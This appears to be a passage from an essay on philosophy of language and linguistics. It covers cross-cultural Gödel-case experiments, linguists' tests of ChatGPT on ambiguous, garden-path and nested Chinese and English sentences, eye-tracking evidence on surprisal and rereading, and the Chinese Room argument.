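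Critics objected that the question was ambiguous. "Whom is John talking about?" can mean whom John has in mind or whom the name stands for in the language, and a student might give different answers to the two. Machery and colleagues had already conceded in 2004 that the groups may have understood the question differently. Stanley (2008), in *What Kripke Should have Said*, objected that the Gödel case is only one of Kripke's many arguments against the descriptive theory. Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, think that experiments should test how people use names, not their opinions about reference. They had participants produce sentences containing names and found that the results counted decisively against the classical descriptive theories.

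*Definite Descriptions and the Alleged East-West Variation* attributes the apparent variation in later studies conducted in Chinese and Japanese to their wording. These languages have no articles, so a noun phrase can be ambiguous where "the" would make its meaning clear in English. In two experiments that avoided such phrases, Japanese speakers' judgments did not clearly differ from those of English speakers. This ambiguity can't explain the 2004 result, because the Hong Kong students read the material in English.

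Attempts to repeat the experiment have had mixed results. In an online atlas of replications, FORRT's record for *Semantics, cross-cultural style* lists a failed replication by Cova and colleagues in 2018 and a mixed result by Islam and Baggio in 2020. Islam and Baggio reproduced the original pattern, but the people who rejected the causal answer did not follow the descriptive theory either.

Two other studies suggest the difference is real. *What is in a name* (2018) tested 40 English-speaking children in the United States and 30 Mandarin-speaking children in China, all aged six to eight. The children judged whether a statement containing the name was true, which avoids asking whom a speaker is talking about, and the cultural difference was already present at that age. *The Gödel case and beyond*, a forthcoming paper listed on PhilPeople, reports five online studies with more than 2,000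 Mandarin speakers. The Gödel case again produced a robust difference from English speakers, but Jonah-style stories and Twin Earth, a thought experiment about whether "water" would refer to a different liquid that looked and behaved the same, did not do so consistently. Participants also responded to invented words for tools and games much as they did to names, which casts doubt on whether these experiments are a good test of theories of reference.

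The difference over the Gödel case therefore seems real, but it concerns only one kind of story and does not establish that Chinese speakers generally hold a descriptive theory of names.

### What this means for a chatbot's names

Koch's argument that the names in a model's output refer to people depends on the causal theory. Mallon and colleagues call this kind of reasoning an argument from reference, because it draws a philosophical conclusion from a theory of what words refer to. They think philosophers should give up such arguments, because a theory of reference that allowed for varying intuitions could no longer support them.

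If names worked differently in different groups, "Gödel" in Kripke's story would refer to Gödel when some people said it and to Schmidt when others did. A language model learns from both groups' sentences and belongs to neither, so there might be no single answer to what the name refers to in its output. This is an inference from the experiments. Mei said in his interview that intuitions may differ with culture, but he did not apply this to reference or to language models.

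The inference weakens Koch's argument only to a limited extent. In most real cases the two theories pick out the same person. For example, the man credited in the training texts with the incompleteness proof is also the man at the start of the causal chain. Koch's own example is also more like the Jonah case than the Gödel case, because Martha has heard one false thing about Obama and it does not single out anyone else. Jonah cases are the ones on which the American and Hong Kong students gave similar answers.

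### Testing ChatGPT with sentences

Linguists have also tested the models themselves. In *如何评估机器的语言能力?*, Zhan Weidong (2023) tested ChatGPT with an example that the Israeli scholar Yehoshua Bar-Hillel had used in 1960 to argue that fully automatic, high-quality translation was out of reach. In "The box was in the pen", the pen must be an enclosure, because a box doesn't fit inside a writing pen. ChatGPT translated "pen" as a fountain pen, even when the surrounding sentences were about a little boy looking for his toy box. It also wrote 一万两千八, a short way of saying 12,800, as 12,008.

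Zhan gave GPT-4 a subtler test, with two versions of a passage in which a woman turns her head towards damp soil. One version places the soil "in front of her" and the other "behind her". Both describe the same scene, since what was behind her before she turned is in front of her afterwards, but GPT-4 said that the scenes were different. Zhan also had it write a pair of passages describing one scene in different words. When Zhan asked it in a separate conversation whether they described the same scene, it contradicted itself. Yet it sometimes wrote excellent pairs, such as a girl reading "in front of" a bookshelf and "under" it. These results show how uneven the models of 2023 were, but they are not evidence about those of late 2026.

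Yuan published a more focused test in 2025, using three kinds of difficult sentence. He identifies the model only as ChatGPT, but three of his examples date from May 2024. He also cites a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language technology, 51 per cent of whom believed that a model trained only on text could really understand language, given enough data and computing power.

One set of sentences contained ambiguous pronouns. In an English passage about the research and development of tunnelling machines, Yuan asked what "It" referred to. ChatGPT chose the machines. Yuan objected that "it" is singular and "machines" plural, and ChatGPT changed its answer to the research and development, which was correct. He takes this as a sign that ChatGPT understood his hint and knew the relevant grammar. But the correction is weak evidence, because the passage had only two plausible answers and he had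 just ruled one out.

A better test used a Chinese sentence saying that Tolkien always opposed 为自己作传, roughly "writing a biography of self", which leaves open who would do the writing. Yuan finds three readings: Tolkien opposed writing his own biography, other people writing his, or other people writing their own. When asked how many meanings the sentence had, ChatGPT gave the first two and correctly identified the second as the more natural.

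Garden-path sentences lead a reader into one interpretation and then make it impossible. Yuan took this one from a story by Lin Jinlan (林斤澜):

骂你的嘴里有我的嘴

The opening characters 骂你 look like "curse you", a verb and its object. The next character, 的, can mark possession, so 你的嘴里 now looks like "in your mouth". The sentence would then mean that "my mouth" is in your mouth, which is absurd, and the verb "curse" would have no role in it. The reader has to go back and read 骂你的 as a description of the mouths, as in "the mouths that curse you". The character 里 now means "among", and the sentence means "Among the mouths that curse you is mine." ChatGPT explained instead that somebody was cursing through another person and directing it from behind the scenes. It did better with lines from a song by Luo Dayou (罗大佑), such as "my hand that passes through your black hair", where it correctly said what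 passes through what.

The last set had clauses inside clauses. Given a chain like "we know they know we know they are lying", ChatGPT correctly said that the people were lying. When Yuan replaced "know" with "believe", it correctly said that this was now uncertain. It gave the same answer for 以为, but missed that this verb often means "wrongly think".

It did badly when the clauses interrupted one another. Yuan used a sentence from a book by the linguist Daniel Everett:

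A man that a woman that a child that a bird that I heard saw knows loves sugar.

The sentence is missing a verb for what the woman does to the man. ChatGPT called it grammatical and filled the gap with "a woman knows a man" without saying so. After Yuan added the missing verb, "likes", ChatGPT could list who did what to whom but still could not produce a sensible Chinese translation. Yuan points out that people struggle too, and that a professional linguist had published the faulty version. He attributes ChatGPT's errors to the rarity of such sentences in the training data and expects that extra training on them would help.

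Yuan judged ChatGPT excellent on pronouns and ordinary nesting, mediocre on garden-path sentences and poor on interrupted clauses. He used only a handful of examples, gave no numerical scores and did not put the same questions to a group of people, so his comparison with human readers is an informed impression.

### Three kinds of meaning

Yuan distinguishes three kinds of meaning based on these results. Linguistic meaning (语言性意义) is what the words and grammar of a sentence convey, such as whose hand passes through whose hair. Communicative meaning (交际意义) includes the feelings and social implications behind the words, such as the sense of loss in Luo's song. Embodied meaning (具身意义) comes from bodily experience. For example, a person who hears the word for tickling may feel an urge to laugh. Yuan concludes that models largely understand linguistic meaning, may miss communicative meaning and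 lack embodied meaning.

The distinction is useful, but his test supports only the first part of that conclusion. He asked almost nothing about feelings, and ChatGPT's output included, without being asked for, the statement that running a hand through someone's hair expresses love or care. His claim about embodied meaning rests on the fact that the model has no body, which he knew before the test, so the test could not have come out differently on that point.

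### Why people reread

Many readers of the Chinese garden path sentence above go back to the beginning. In *Eye movements reveal a dissociation between prediction and structural processing difficulty*, Timkey, Huang and colleagues (2026) measured this in English by tracking the eyes of 368 native speakers. One of their sentences was "The suspect showed the file deserves further investigation after the murder trial." Readers tend to assume that the suspect showed somebody the file, until they reach "deserves" and realize their mistake. Adding "that" after "showed" prevents the mistake, so the difference between the two versions measures how much the mistake disrupts reading.

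The researchers tested whether this difficulty comes only from meeting an unlikely word. They measured unlikeliness by surprisal, which has the same formula as a language model's training error but uses base-2 logarithms, so its unit is the bit. A word with a probability of one eighth has a surprisal of 3 bits. Using 409 sets of surprisal estimates from language models, they calculated how much each extra bit slows readers down in ordinary sentences, then used the result to predict reading times for the difficult sentences. If surprisal explains all the difficulty, the same relationship should hold for both kinds of sentence.

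| Extra cost of the misleading version | Readers | Closest or largest model prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Time on the critical word when readers then moved on | 17 ms | 12 ms |
| Rate of looking back from the critical word | 92% higher | 8% higher |
| Time until readers who looked back got past the critical word | 313 ms | 29 ms |
| The same time for the following word | 584 ms | 29 ms |

Surprisal predicted the small delay when readers kept going, but almost none of the delay when they went back. The gap is too large for poor estimates to explain. On the assumption most favorable to surprisal, each bit adds 12.4 ms of rereading, and the highest surprisal of any word in the experiment, from the model behind that figure, was 25 bits. Even a jump from 0 to 25 bits would add only 310 ms, while the lowest plausible value for the effect at the following word was 419 ms. Timkey and colleagues think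 that readers who go back are repairing a mistaken analysis of the sentence, which is a separate process from prediction.

Other work from 2026 mostly agrees. In *Deconstructing sentence disambiguation by joint latent modeling of reading paradigms* (2026), Paape, Linzen and Vasishth compare four methods of measuring reading and also conclude that surprisal is not enough. *Why are language models less surprised than humans?* (2026) finds that models get the direction of garden-path effects right but not their size. But *An Existence Proof for Neural Language Models That Can Explain Garden-Path Effects* (2026) argues that some neural language models can explain the effects through surprisal. If so, such a model is possible, which is compatible with the failure of the 409 estimates.

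None of this shows that language models fail to understand hard sentences. Timkey and colleagues used the models to predict readers' eye movements, and never asked a model what a sentence meant. The US National Science Foundation's summary, *What human reading reveals about AI prediction capabilities*, describes the finding correctly. In China, Zhang Jiaxin (张佳欣, 2026) reported it under the headline *会"说人话"的AI为何"读不懂人话"* (roughly, "Why AI that can talk like a human 'can't understand human language'"), which the study doesn't support. Larger models with more training data predicted smaller garden-path effects and so matched human readers less well, which would mean that better language models understand less if matching readers' eye movements were a measure of understanding.

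The study doesn't update Yuan's results either. Its models include GPT-2 and others with at most 12 billion parameters, but not the chatbots of late 2026. To update the results, researchers would have to give current models new garden-path and nested sentences, ask them who did what to whom, and ask people the same questions.

### Right answers and the Chinese Room

A perfect score on such a test would not refute Searle, who assumed from the start that the man in the room gives perfect answers, and a poor score would show only that the program was worse than the one he imagined, not that he was right. Yuan asks how ChatGPT could have corrected its answer about "It" without understanding his hint and knowing that a pronoun must agree in number. Searle would reply that a good enough rulebook also covers hints and pronoun agreement.

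Tests can settle narrower disputes, such as the one over Xu's claim that language models' answers fall short of those in the Chinese Room. They can also expose a model that has memorised familiar sentences. Yuan, for example, replaced "know" with "believe", which should change the answer, and it did. A defender of the systems reply can take consistent success on many such changes as evidence of the rich internal organisation that, on this view, makes a system understand. Searle would accept that the organisation is there but still ask why it amounts to understanding, a question that more test sentences would not answer.
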